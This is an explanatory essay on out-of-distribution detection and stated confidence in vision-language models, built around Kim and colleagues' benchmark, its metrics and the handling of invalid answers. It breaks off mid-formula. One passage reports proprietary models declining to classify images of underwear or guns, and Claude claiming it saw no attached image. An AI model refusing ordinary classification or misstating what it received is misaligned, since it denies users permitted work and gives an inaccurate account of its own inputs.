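# Whether large vision-language models can detect out-of-distribution inputs, and whether the confidence they state in words can be trusted

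## What does "out of distribution" mean for a model trained on much of the internet?

A large vision-language model (LVLM), such as GPT-4o, Gemini or Qwen-VL, takes an image and a written prompt and answers in text. Developers usually build a service on an LVLM for a limited job, such as telling two hundred kinds of object apart, but users eventually upload pictures unrelated to that job. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of catching those pictures. The pictures the service is meant to handle are in-distribution (ID).

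An LVLM answers in text, so it can also state its confidence in an answer, and users would like to know whether to trust that number. In *Reflexive Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) tested stated confidence and out-of-distribution detection together. They gave LVLMs of 2024 a list of categories, asked for a confidence in each, and checked whether the numbers could be used to identify images that fitted none of them. Interpreting such results takes some background, because the term "out of distribution" comes from an older kind of model and does not fit LVLMs exactly.

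### From an image to an answer

The older kind is the image classifier, a neural network trained on labelled pictures from a fixed set of categories. It turns an image into a long list of numbers called features. A final layer turns the features into one raw score per category, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The classifier's answer is the category with the largest share. A classifier for cats and dogs has no third option, so its two shares add up to one even for a photograph of an airplane.

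The usual remedy is to add a detector that flags the image as OOD if the largest share falls below a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this share instead measures how sure the network is about *which* of its known labels to assign. If the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs, the network can be very sure of a wrong label. Detectors that use the features directly have a related problem. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on the distance to the training features distinguished the dogs from the known categories barely better than chance, because training had given the network no reason to learn how dogs differ from cats.

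CLIP-type models bring in text. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts collected from the internet. It has one encoder for images and one for texts, and training pushes the two vectors of a matching pair to point the same way. To classify an image, the user types the category names, and a template turns each into a phrase like "a photo of a dog". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, write the rest of the calculation as

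$$p(y_k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}$$

where $v$ is the image vector, $t_k$ is the vector for the $k$-th phrase, $\cos$ measures how closely the two directions agree, and $\tau$ is a scaling factor. This is softmax again, but over names that the user can change at will without retraining anything. If none of the names fits the image, all the similarities should be low, and a detector can use that.

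An LVLM reads the image and the prompt together and writes an answer piece by piece, so any such table of scores has to come from the text it writes. Kim and colleagues put the category names in the prompt, asked for a confidence number for each one, and extracted the numbers from the reply. They excluded replies that broke the required format from the scoring. When the prompt gave only the list of categories, the models often named the object in the image instead of keeping to the list. Kim and colleagues therefore added a rejection class, *none of these classes*, and explained its role in the prompt. They applied a softmax to all the confidence numbers, including the one for the rejection class, and used the highest resulting value among the ID classes as the OOD score. A high score means the input is probably ID, and a low score means it is probably OOD.

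### Why the old definition breaks

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the classical definition, in which an OOD image comes from a different distribution than the training data. For most tasks, the survey takes this to mean the distribution of labels, so an image is OOD if its label does not occur in training. *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), reports no precise definition in the literature and supplies one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if some regions hold nearly all of its probability and almost none of the reference's. The paper's example is a photograph of a car, with a collection of labelled animals as the reference.

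This works well when the researcher has the training set. For example, anyone can check that apples are not among the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

Nobody can check an image against GPT-4o's training data, because OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes that data only in broad categories: public web pages, code and mathematics, images, audio and video, and material from partnerships, such as paywalled archives. Such limited disclosure is common in the industry, and it has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data is among the subjects on which companies disclose least.

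Even if the training data were fully disclosed, defining OOD as whatever is missing from them would not work, because the data are too broad. A large share of the web probably includes almost every everyday category, so almost none would count as OOD, which doesn't help someone running a service for two hundred kinds of object. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that what counts as OOD for a CLIP user has nothing to do with CLIP's pretraining data or with how well CLIP generalises.

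### The prompt draws the boundary

They instead define an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the ID classes that the user has written down. Kim and colleagues apply this definition to LVLMs. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of class names in the prompt, an image is ID when its true label is in $\mathcal{Y}$ and OOD otherwise.

One of their test images shows a caracal, a wild cat that was not among the 200 classes listed in the prompt. The open-source model InternVL2-26B named the animal, described its black-tufted ears and reddish coat, mentioned that it lives in Africa and parts of the Middle East, and chose *none of these classes* with a confidence of 99. The image was OOD even though the model recognized the animal. Adding "caracal" to the list would make the same photograph ID. OOD in this sense means that the image matches no class on the list, and it doesn't indicate whether the model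 has seen similar images before.

The list definition covers only one way an image can be unexpected. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives examples of two. A bicycle shown to a system that has no category for bicycles is a *semantic shift*, because the category is new. The usual categories seen at night are a *covariate shift*, because the images look different but the labels stay the same. Under the list definition, covariate-shifted images are still ID. Zhang and colleagues agree, arguing that a good system should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog.

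That is a choice, and a reasonable person could make it differently. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) contrasts it with failure detection, where a covariate-shifted image counts as ID only if the model classifies it correctly. The thinking is that one should not penalise a detector for throwing out an image the classifier was about to get wrong. Yang and colleagues add that in high-risk work such as medical image classification, the operator may want the system to refuse anything that deviates from the training conditions at all. For a job like that, a prompt that lists only categories leaves out half of the specification. (Unusual images of familiar things get a section of their own later.)

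The distinction also affects how to interpret older results. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that detectors built to catch new categories had mostly detected changes in how the images looked. They did well as long as the OOD images looked very different, but they wrongly flagged known categories seen under new conditions.

Researchers divide semantically shifted images into near-OOD images, which closely resemble the ID classes, and far-OOD images, which do not. If the ten CIFAR-10 categories are ID, a photograph of a bottle is near-OOD because it shows a specific object, like the ID photographs, while a handwritten digit is far-OOD.

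Zhang and colleagues found the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the much larger collection behind the main LVLM results, too diverse to sort outside images by meaning. They instead tested existing detectors on each OOD dataset and called the hard datasets "near" and the easy ones "far". Kim and colleagues, who use a 200-class version with the same OOD datasets, describe the split as semantic distance. It seems safer to read "near" on this benchmark as "hard for earlier detectors", so it is less surprising when a new detector also struggles there. The labels also apply to whole datasets and are a poor guide to any single image. One of the "far" sets contains a green bird that GPT-4o took for a lorikeet, one of the listed classes, with a confidence of 94.72.

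### Novelty, or obedience to a list?

An obvious objection to the list definition is that it changes what OOD detection tests. The original purpose was to find out whether a model can detect inputs it is poorly equipped to handle. A model that recognises a caracal and reports that the word is missing from the prompt is following an instruction about an input it can handle well.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *OODBench*. They define OOD relative to the model and what it learned in training. They consider any test built from supposedly unseen categories ill-posed for these models, because the categories are open-ended and overlap, and unverifiable, because most training sets are unavailable. They propose asking instead whether training covered the meaning of an object well enough. Under their definition, an object in a picture is OOD if it has little to do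 with the picture's main subject or appears in an anomalous form. To find such cases, they score pairs of images and object names with several CLIP-type models. The pairs that all the models flag form the hard set, and those that only some flag form the simple set. People then check the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions.

The complaint about the list definition is right, because a good result on a list-based test does not show that the model would notice something new to it. It is unclear whether the alternative measures novelty either. Lin and colleagues report negligible overlap in meaning between their images and the training data of open-source models. For closed models like GPT-4o, they have to rely on a drop in accuracy on the images they selected. But accuracy drops on hard images generally, and a half-hidden fork at the edge of a street scene is hard to recognise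 however many forks the model trained on. Their test looks like a useful test of difficult recognition rather than of novelty.

Defining the boundary by a list of classes also has a good defense, because a deployed system needs exactly this boundary. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. Selfies are not new to a model trained on the web, but the classifier still has to reject them because no food label would be useful. The operator knows which inputs belong to the task and needs the system to reject the rest, so a detector that only follows the operator's list is still doing what the operator needs.

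The list approach also avoids part of a problem with classifiers. Li, Lu and colleagues consider adding an "anything else" category and find that it works only when the training examples for that category resemble the outside inputs the classifier later receives. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. The network rejected bottles and cans well enough but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An LVLM gets its rejection class as a sentence in the prompt, and its training has covered far more than the listed categories, so it may well have the information that the small network lacked. The next section examines the evidence on whether it uses that information.

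The reply does not fix the lists themselves, which can be sloppy. Another image in Kim and colleagues' test shows a spider whose true label is the species *Araneus gemma*, so it counts as OOD. InternVL2-26B answered "spider web", which was on the list, with a confidence of 99.99, and pointed to the web visible in the picture. The scoring treats this as a failure to detect an OOD image, though many people would call it a fair answer.

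### Stated and internal confidence

The 99.99 in that answer is *stated* confidence, which the model generates as text in the same way as the words around it. Nothing forces such numbers to add up to 100. In one example from Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o was given an image of a centipede and assigned 40 to "centipede", 45 to "snail" and 80 to *none of these classes*, a total of 165.

*Internal* confidence is measured from the model's computation. Before an LVLM writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A researcher with access can record these probabilities or examine the network's hidden states. A classifier's softmax shares are also internal, so nearly all of the older OOD literature is about internal confidence, while Kim and colleagues' test uses only stated confidence. Internal and stated confidence can differ, because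 the probability that the model will write "99" next is not the same quantity as a 99% chance that its answer is right.

### Measuring it, with ten answers

Two of the standard measures come from OOD detection. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn ID image scores higher than a randomly drawn OOD image, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

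FPR at 95% TPR (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD images that the system accepts at a single threshold, set so that it accepts 95% of the ID images. With 20 ID images, the threshold is the 19th-highest ID score. If 3 of 10 OOD images reach that score, the FPR is 30%. A few ID images with very low scores can lower the threshold and sharply raise the FPR while barely changing AUROC.

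Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive cases, so their FPR is the share of in-distribution images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. Treating in-distribution images as the positive cases instead leaves AUROC unchanged but alters the FPR, so FPR figures from different papers are not always comparable.

The same AUROC also works for right and wrong answers in place of ID and OOD images. Suppose a model answers ten questions and states these confidences (the numbers are invented):

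| Confidence (%) | 99 | 97 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 69 | 67 | 65 | 63 | 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Six answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 17 of these pairs: two for the wrong answer at 95, four for the one at 69, five for the one at 65 and all six for the one at 61. The AUROC is therefore 17/24, or 70.8%. It measures *discrimination*, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

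*Calibration* asks something else, whether the numbers mean what they say, so that of all answers given at 80% confidence about 80% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

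The ten answers fall into two bins, each ten points wide. The upper five have an average confidence of 95%, and four of them (80%) are right, a gap of 15 points. The lower five average 65%, and two (40%) are right, a gap of 25 points. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 7.5 + 12.5 = 20 points.

If the model gives the same ten answers but states 60% confidence every time, all ten fall into one bin. Confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so the ECE is zero and the model is perfectly calibrated. But all 24 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 50% and the stated confidence can't be used to choose which answers to double-check.

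Calibration can also improve while discrimination stays the same. If 20 points are subtracted from each of the original confidence scores, the upper bin averages 75% against an accuracy of 80%, and the lower one 45% against 40%, so the ECE falls from 20 points to 5. The AUROC is still 70.8% because the order of the answers has not changed. Given some answers with known results, one can correct calibration with simple arithmetic and without changing the model, but no rescaling that keeps the order will improve discrimination.

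An OOD score need not be calibrated. Yang and colleagues note that ODIN, an early detection method, rescales a classifier's outputs to widen the gap between ID and OOD images, and that the rescaled outputs may no longer be meaningful as measures of confidence in the prediction.

The last measure, AURC (the area under the risk-coverage curve), summarizes the error rate a user would see by accepting only the most confident answers. It is the average of the error rates for the most confident answer, the top two, and so on up to all ten. For the ten answers above, AURC is 25.1%. A perfect ranking would give 11.3%, and a ranking with no information would give 40% on average, which is the overall error rate. Lower is better, but AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a model that is often wrong cannot score well however good its ranking.

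ECE and AURC can also rank real models differently, as they did in the toy example. On the ID images of CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues found that GLM-4v, an open-source LVLM, had the lowest ECE of any model, at 0.59 points, compared with 1.18 for GPT-4o. But GLM-4v's AURC was 28.4%, while GPT-4o's was 1.0%. Choosing between the two by ECE alone would therefore favor GLM-4v, even though its accepted answers were wrong far more often.

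## How well do these models notice an image that fits none of the listed classes?

When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, it noticed most images from outside the listed classes if they looked little like those classes. It did clearly worse on lookalikes, and most of the open-source models did badly on them. The test covered the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and six open-source models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results describe that generation. They still need careful reading, partly because the scores leave out more than a quarter of some models' answers.

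### Getting 201 numbers out of a chat model

Earlier studies of stated confidence in LVLMs measured only the model's confidence in its predicted class. Kim and colleagues needed a confidence value for each of 200 classes and another for the rejection class. For InternVL2-76B, the largest open-source model in the test, the prompt is 5,350 tokens long and a complete reply is nearly 2,000. A simple prompt often failed, so they built the final one by adding parts to address the failures.

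The task description lists the class names and asks for a prediction and a confidence in every class. The next part adds a rejection class, *none of these classes*, to stop models from answering with names outside the list. Models should choose it when they cannot place the image in a listed class, are unsure whether it belongs to one, or would need some other class. If a model rejects a blurry photograph of a dog from a listed class because it is unsure, it has followed the prompt, but the answer counts as a mistake.

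Some replies gave the highest confidence to one class but named another as the prediction. Others gave every class 0 or left classes out. The guidelines therefore require a number between 0 and 100 for every class, with at least one above zero, and a prediction that is on the list and has the highest number. The numbers don't have to add up to 100, because Kim and colleagues found that the answers improved without that requirement, particularly for OOD images.

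The last part of the prompt gives examples of the required answer format. When given only one example, the model tended to copy it whatever the image showed, so the prompt includes two, one that picks a listed class and one that picks *none of these classes*.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of these additions for InternVL2-76B on 4,170 images. With only the task description and rejection class, the model gave 1,280 faulty answers. Adding the ID example reduced that to 849, adding the guidelines to 631, and adding the OOD example to 147. They credit the guidelines especially with fixing omitted scores, which fell from 731 to 493 when the guidelines were added, but the OOD example then reduced them to 34. On these counts, showing the model a correctly formatted rejection helped more than describing the format. However, the parts were added cumulatively, so a different order might have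 changed how much each one reduced the errors.

### The images and the scores

The main benchmark is the 200-class version of ImageNet from OpenOOD v1.5. To save time and money, Kim and colleagues used a quarter of each dataset, or 23,031 images in total, of which 2,200 are in-distribution (ID). The near-OOD images come from NINCO (1,304 images) and SSB-Hard (11,770). The other 7,757 images are far-OOD and come from iNaturalist (photographs of species), Textures (surfaces and patterns), and OpenImage-O (more general images).

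SSB-Hard is hard because its images can resemble listed classes. GPT-4o labelled an image of a yellowhammer, a small yellow bird, as a goldfinch, which was on the list. The far sets also contain a few misleading images, such as a scaly surface from Textures that GPT-4o labelled "goldfish".

The table gives AUROC in percent, computed from valid answers only. The near and far columns are simple averages over the datasets, while the last column pools all the OOD images. OpenCLIP is an open-source CLIP-type model. The bottom three rows are detectors built on ordinary image classifiers, and their results come from the OpenOOD leaderboard and cover the whole benchmark.

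| Model | Valid answers (%) | ID accuracy (%) | SSB-Hard | Near average | iNaturalist | Far average | All OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 89.8 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 88.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.9 | 88.8 | 77.4 | 83.2 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4 | 86.1 | 58.1 | 65.1 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 73.7 |
| GLM-4v (9B) | 89.0 | 69.4 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 77.9 |
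| InternVL2-76B | 97.4 | 88.3 | 62.4 | 67.3 | 95.6 | 92.4 | 74.1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 62.7 | 90.2 | 52.5 | 55.4 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 61.6 |
| InternVL2-4B | 71.0 | 63.5 | 52.5 | 54.1 | 62.1 | 65.9 | 56.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (7B) | 71.6 | 2.5 | 49.0 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 100 | 87.4 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 92.5 | 90.9 | 83.5 |
| AugMix+ASH | – | 87.0 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 95.8 | 94.7 | – |
| SCALE | – | 86.4 | – | 84.8 | – | 94.0 | – |
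| fDBD | – | 86.4 | – | 84.3 | – | 93.5 | – |

The sixth open-source model, Qwen-VL-Chat, is missing because it produced only 107 valid answers.

The pooled column depends heavily on SSB-Hard, which supplies more than half of the OOD images. If the five OOD datasets counted equally, GPT-4o would score 92.8% instead of 88.5%. Neither figure is more correct. The pooled score of a real service would depend on how many of its OOD uploads resemble the listed classes, which can't be determined from a benchmark.

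The error rates at a fixed threshold show the gap between near and far more starkly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, GPT-4o accepted only 2% of the iNaturalist images but 39% of those from SSB-Hard. That is a lot of yellowhammers. OpenCLIP did much worse on the same measure, accepting 43% and 71%. (For several open-source models this rate was 100%, because of how their scores cluster, which the next section explains.)

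GPT-4o matches or beats the best image-only detectors, as Kim and colleagues conclude the proprietary models generally do, though its lead over AugMix+ASH on SSB-Hard is only 1.4 points. Their conclusion is wrong for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on near-OOD images, where all three image-only detectors lead it by more than 17 points. Claude is also worse than GLM-4v at ranking near-OOD images, although GLM-4v is far less accurate on the ID classes.

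### Recognising the object is not enough

These results suggest that some LVLMs fail to use information they may well have for rejecting an image. InternVL2-26B had the highest ID accuracy in the table and could describe an unlisted animal in detail, as it did with the caracal. Yet on a 5% sample of the benchmark, it chose *none of these classes* for only 27% of the OOD images to which it gave a valid answer. InternVL2-76B did so for 56% and GPT-4o for 84%.

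Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might choose a listed class even when the image fits none of them. One is that its training pairs images with matching texts, so it has few examples of text that does not fit the image. The other is that later training to follow instructions may have made it less likely to go beyond the prompt. Both are plausible, but the study has no experiment that could confirm either or distinguish between them.

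LLaVA-v1.6 had the opposite problem. It labelled most of the ID images *none of these classes*, so its accuracy was 2.5%. When asked to explain its answer for a photograph of a junco, which was on the list, it said that the image showed a bird and that a bird did not belong to any of the 200 classes. It had apparently recognised the broad category but failed to connect it with the specific name. A model like this rejects nearly every OOD image, so it would look impressive if it were tested only on those. The failure shows in its AUROC, because ID images scored no higher than OOD ones.

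Kim and colleagues observe that models with better recognition generally detect OOD images better, and the LLaVA-v1.6 results certainly support the idea that detection requires a minimum level of recognition. Above that level, the link between recognition and detection looks weak. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, InternVL2-76B and InternVL2-26B all had ID accuracies between 88% and 91%, but their pooled AUROC ranged from 88.5% down to 61.6%.

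### Ten classes instead of 200

Most models did much better on CIFAR-10, which has small images and ten classes, than on ImageNet200. GPT-4o had a pooled AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 96.0% for OpenCLIP and 93.7% for LLaVA-v1.6, which had scored near chance on ImageNet200. On the near-OOD images, which come from the related CIFAR-100 collection, GPT-4o scored 96.6%.

Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models cope with low resolution, but acknowledge that fewer and coarser classes also help. The experiment changes all of these at once, so it cannot show how much each matters. LLaVA-v1.6's result seems easier to explain by the classes than by the resolution, because a model that recognises "a bird" can do well when "bird" is on the list. The mix of OOD images also makes the task easier, since over 60% of them are handwritten digits or house numbers, which are hard to confuse with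 a class such as "truck".

GLM-4v, however, fell from 77.9% to 67.8%. Qwen-VL-Chat gave enough valid answers to be scored this time, but it reached only 31%, well below guessing, because it tended to give the listed classes more confidence on OOD images than on ID ones. GPT-4o's score was excellent, but it gave a valid answer to only 66% of the images.

Results on this benchmark also did not improve consistently with model size. On ImageNet200, the three InternVL2 models improved with size, from 56.9% at 4 billion parameters to 61.6% at 26 billion and 74.1% at 76 billion, which Kim and colleagues describe under the heading of a scaling law. But on CIFAR-10, the 26B model beat the 76B model in pooled AUROC (96.7% against 94.3%) and ID accuracy (96.2% against 90.9%). The three models also contain language models from different families, so size is not the only difference between them. GLM-4v,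 with 9 billion parameters, outscored all three on ImageNet200. Three models are too few to establish a scaling law, and these results support little more than the possibility that larger versions tend to do better on long lists of classes.

### The order of the list

The order of the 200 class names in the prompt should make no difference. Kim and colleagues tested this with InternVL2-26B on the 5% sample. They had GPT-4o sort the classes into groups such as birds, domestic dogs and vehicles. For each ID image, they moved the correct class's group to the start or end of the list. In another condition, they shuffled all the names.

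Putting the right group of class names first improved both accuracy and OOD detection over the original order, while putting it last or shuffling the names made both worse. Kim and colleagues infer that the model favours names that appear early in the list. They suggest this is because training texts usually mention the main object near the beginning, but that explanation is a guess.

Someone running a service couldn't get this improvement, because moving the right group to the front requires knowing the answer. The improvement also comes entirely from the ID images. OOD images have no right group, so Kim and colleagues shuffled the list for those images both when the right group went first for the ID images and when it went last. The experiment does show that the same image and the same classes can get a different score because of an arbitrary choice in the prompt. An operator could at least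 try several orders before settling on a threshold.

### The answers left out of the score

All of these scores exclude invalid answers. Kim and colleagues treat following the format as one of a model's abilities, and they report the share of valid answers next to the other results. But 3,225 of GPT-4o's 3,342 invalid answers were statements that it could not identify the image. Excluding those is harder to justify than excluding garbled formatting.

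The main kinds of invalid answer on ImageNet200 were these (a few rarer kinds are left out, so rows need not add up exactly):

| Model | Invalid answers | Could not identify the image | Prediction did not match the highest confidence | Named a class not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3,342 | 3,225 | 105 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4,516 | 2,550 | 28 | 1,940 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,861 | 208 | 1,558 | 71 |
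| GLM-4v | 2,533 | 1,419 | 775 | 339 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 6,535 | 0 | 6,533 | 0 |
| InternVL2-76B | 607 | 0 | 212 | 353 |

Claude gave 1,940 answers that were not on the list. If such an answer correctly names an unlisted object, Claude has detected that the image doesn't fit, but the scoring discards the answer because of its wording. Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,940 were correct names. In their appendix, they also describe failures to identify the image as rare for Claude, which is hard to reconcile with their count of 2,550.

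GPT-4o's rejection rate depends on how invalid answers are counted. The 5% sample contains 3,770 OOD images. GPT-4o answered *none of these classes* for 2,751 of them and gave an invalid answer for 492. Its rejection rate is 73% if invalid answers count as misses, 86% if they count as rejections, and 84%, the figure given earlier, if they are excluded. A user told that the model cannot identify a picture would probably consider the picture rejected, but an operator might consider the response a failure because it is unusable.

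Counting invalid answers as rejections does not raise GPT-4o's AUROC, because the model also gave invalid answers to 26 of the 400 ID images. If every invalid answer gets the lowest possible OOD score, those 26 images drop to the bottom along with the OOD images that got invalid answers. The published counts then imply an AUROC of roughly 86% to 88%, depending on how ties are handled, compared with 89.9% for the valid answers in this sample. Excluding invalid answers therefore slightly overstates GPT-4o's performance, even compared with the most favourable way of counting them.

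Kim and colleagues describe the invalid answers as evenly spread across the datasets, but by the same counts, GPT-4o's invalid rate was 13% on OOD images and 6.5% on ID images. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that an image is OOD. An explicit *none of these classes* is much stronger evidence, because among valid answers, GPT-4o gave it at least about nine times as often for OOD images as for ID images.

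Models sometimes refuse to classify an image for reasons unrelated to recognition. SSB-Hard includes pictures of underwear and Uzi submachine guns, and all three proprietary models declined to classify such images, while the open-source models classified them. Given a photograph of underwear, Claude replied that it could see no attached image. Kim and colleagues think that the proprietary models also decline when they are uncertain, which would make some refusals a crude form of detection. We cannot confirm this from the replies, because a model's apology for not identifying an image reads much the same whether the cause was a content policy or a poor view of the object.

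Dropping invalid answers also means that each model may be graded on a different and perhaps easier set of images. To check this, Kim and colleagues scored OpenCLIP on just the images GPT-4o had answered validly. OpenCLIP's pooled AUROC rose only from 83.5% to 84.3%, still about four points behind GPT-4o. They also left out Qwen-VL-Chat and compared the other models on the 5,707 images that all of them had answered validly. GPT-4o scored 86.4% there, Gemini 1.5 Pro 82.1% and OpenCLIP 81.7%. The ranking stayed the same, though Gemini's lead over OpenCLIP shrank from 2.2 points to 0.4. GPT-4o's score on SSB-Hard fell from 81.4% to 77.1%.

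These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4o ranked first only because it skipped the hard images. They don't show how it would have done on the images it skipped, and the shared set is only a quarter of the benchmark.

### How much better is this than CLIP?

OpenCLIP was the only CLIP-type model in the comparison, and researchers have built many detectors on CLIP that outperform plain similarity to the class names. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine CLIP-based detectors on the same five OOD datasets, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID. The detectors' AUROC ranged from 90.4% to 94.8% on the far sets and from 60.4% to 82.5% on the near sets.

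The 82.5% came from CLIPN-A, which adds negated prompts to the ordinary ones. GPT-4o's results on NINCO and SSB-Hard also average about 82.5% when weighted by the number of images. The comparison is rough, because the class lists differ and GPT-4o's figure leaves out its invalid answers. But CLIPN-A had a class list five times as long. On lookalikes, GPT-4o seems to have beaten a plain CLIP detector but not the best ones. On far-OOD images it probably had a real lead, at about 97% against 94.8% for the best CLIP-based method.

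No CLIP-based detector was best on every benchmark. NegLabel, the best on the far sets, scored only 70.4% on the near sets. Noda and colleagues also built a benchmark by splitting sibling classes within ImageNet, so that a dalmatian might be in-distribution and a Great Pyrenees out-of-distribution. A third method, NegPrompt, scored highest on that benchmark, with 81.0%.

Recognition and detection were only loosely related in CLIP, as they are in the LVLMs. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, training CLIP's prompts on a few labelled images raised accuracy at familiar camera locations from 7.6% to 40.8%, but detection AUROC over the whole benchmark fell from 76.4% to 71.4% under the same scoring rule.

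Many of these detectors use something like a rejection class. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, studied a typical version, which adds $M$ phrases such as "an unrelated object" to the $K$ class names. If $s_i$ is the similarity between the image and phrase $i$, and $\hat{k}$ is the best-matching class name, the OOD score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\exp(s_{\hat{k}}/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K+M}\exp(s_i/\tau)}$$

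This is CLIP's usual softmax, with the same scaling factor $\tau$, except that the added phrases appear only in the denominator, so an image that matches them well gets a lower score. In Kim and colleagues' softmax, the confidence in *none of these classes* also appears only in the denominator.

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID, this detector averaged 92.6% AUROC over four OOD datasets, compared with 87.8% for the best image-only method in the study. This seems to conflict with the table above, where the image-only detectors beat OpenCLIP on average. The results probably differ because Lee and colleagues used older and simpler image-only methods, such as thresholding the largest softmax probability.

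Lee and colleagues also tested degraded inputs. Blur and most kinds of image noise made little difference, but rewording the class prompts mattered more. They replaced words with synonyms and restructured sentences, then measured how far the text vectors moved from the originals. AUROC tended to fall more as that distance grew, with a correlation of about −0.42. They call the method highly sensitive to phrasing, but at that correlation, distance accounts for less than a fifth of the variation, so it doesn't help an operator much in predicting which rewording will lower AUROC.

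Another of their results, more useful in practice, is that adding "a photo of a pet" to the outside phrases made detection considerably worse when the ID classes were pet breeds. The same happened with food, birds and dogs. The phrase was meant to match images outside the listed classes, but it also matched images within them. Kim and colleagues report no comparable experiment for LVLMs that changes only the wording of the rejection class. Wording probably matters there too, since order alone affected InternVL2-26B.

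### Models of 2025 and 2026

A limited search found no rerun of this test on newer generative models (the GPT-5 series, Gemini 2.5 or later, Claude 4 or later, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL or InternVL3), though one may well exist. The newer studies it did find address related questions or, like *Vision Also You Need* (2026), propose a new detector that includes a multimodal language model and compare it with CLIP-based ones. Lin and colleagues include Qwen2.5-VL, but they test a different task, answering yes-or-no questions about objects in a scene.

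*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) uses a similar set-up, in which models choose from a list of classes for ImageNet photographs, but it has no OOD images. It shows that models still have trouble keeping to a list. Depending on the kind of image label, Qwen3-VL named a class outside the list in 8.7% to 24.2% of cases, and GPT-4o in 3.4% to 16.4%. Under Kim and colleagues' longer prompt, GPT-4o did so only 10 times in 23,031. The tests differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the prompt, but an operator who leaves out the guidelines and the rejection class should expect some answers outside the list from newer models too.

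Qwen3-VL was also more accurate when it named the object freely and the researchers then matched that name to the nearest class, while GPT-4o was more accurate when given the list. For models like Qwen3-VL, it might be worth asking for a free description and checking it against the list afterwards, which would also avoid the effect of class order. Nobody seems to have tested this as a way of detecting OOD images.

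*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) provides the best evidence on recent proprietary models. It tests whether models can tell that an image is unrelated to the question asked about it. With a structured prompt, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and two large Qwen2.5-VL models matched or beat the 83.5% accuracy of a purpose-built detector. Weaker models, including LLaVA-OV and Gemma3-4B, were right only 25% to 55% of the time, mostly because they accepted unrelated images. Phi-3.5-Vision, like LLaVA-v1.6, rejected nearly everything, and its accuracy was about 47%.

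An image unrelated to the question is usually more like a far-OOD image than like a yellowhammer shown with a list of classes that includes goldfinch. These results make it likely that the strongest models of 2026 would at least match GPT-4o on the far sets, where GPT-4o left little room to improve. A rerun would be more informative on SSB-Hard.

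## Why do the stated scores cluster at 0 and 100, and what does that do to detection?

InternVL2-76B rejected more than half of the OOD images in Kim and colleagues' test, yet it was one of several open-source models with a false positive rate of 100%. That rate should mean that it accepted every OOD image, but the measure is unreliable when nearly all of a model's OOD scores are either 0 or 100, as they are here. Kim and colleagues attribute the clustering to the models, which tend to give 100 to one class and 0 to all the others, and they call for better calibration. The models probably cause much of the clustering, but the softmax that turns the stated numbers into a score would produce it too.

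### From 201 stated numbers to one score

Let $s_i$ be the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the model states for listed class $i$, let $m$ be the highest of these numbers, and let $n$ be its confidence in the rejection class. The OOD score is then

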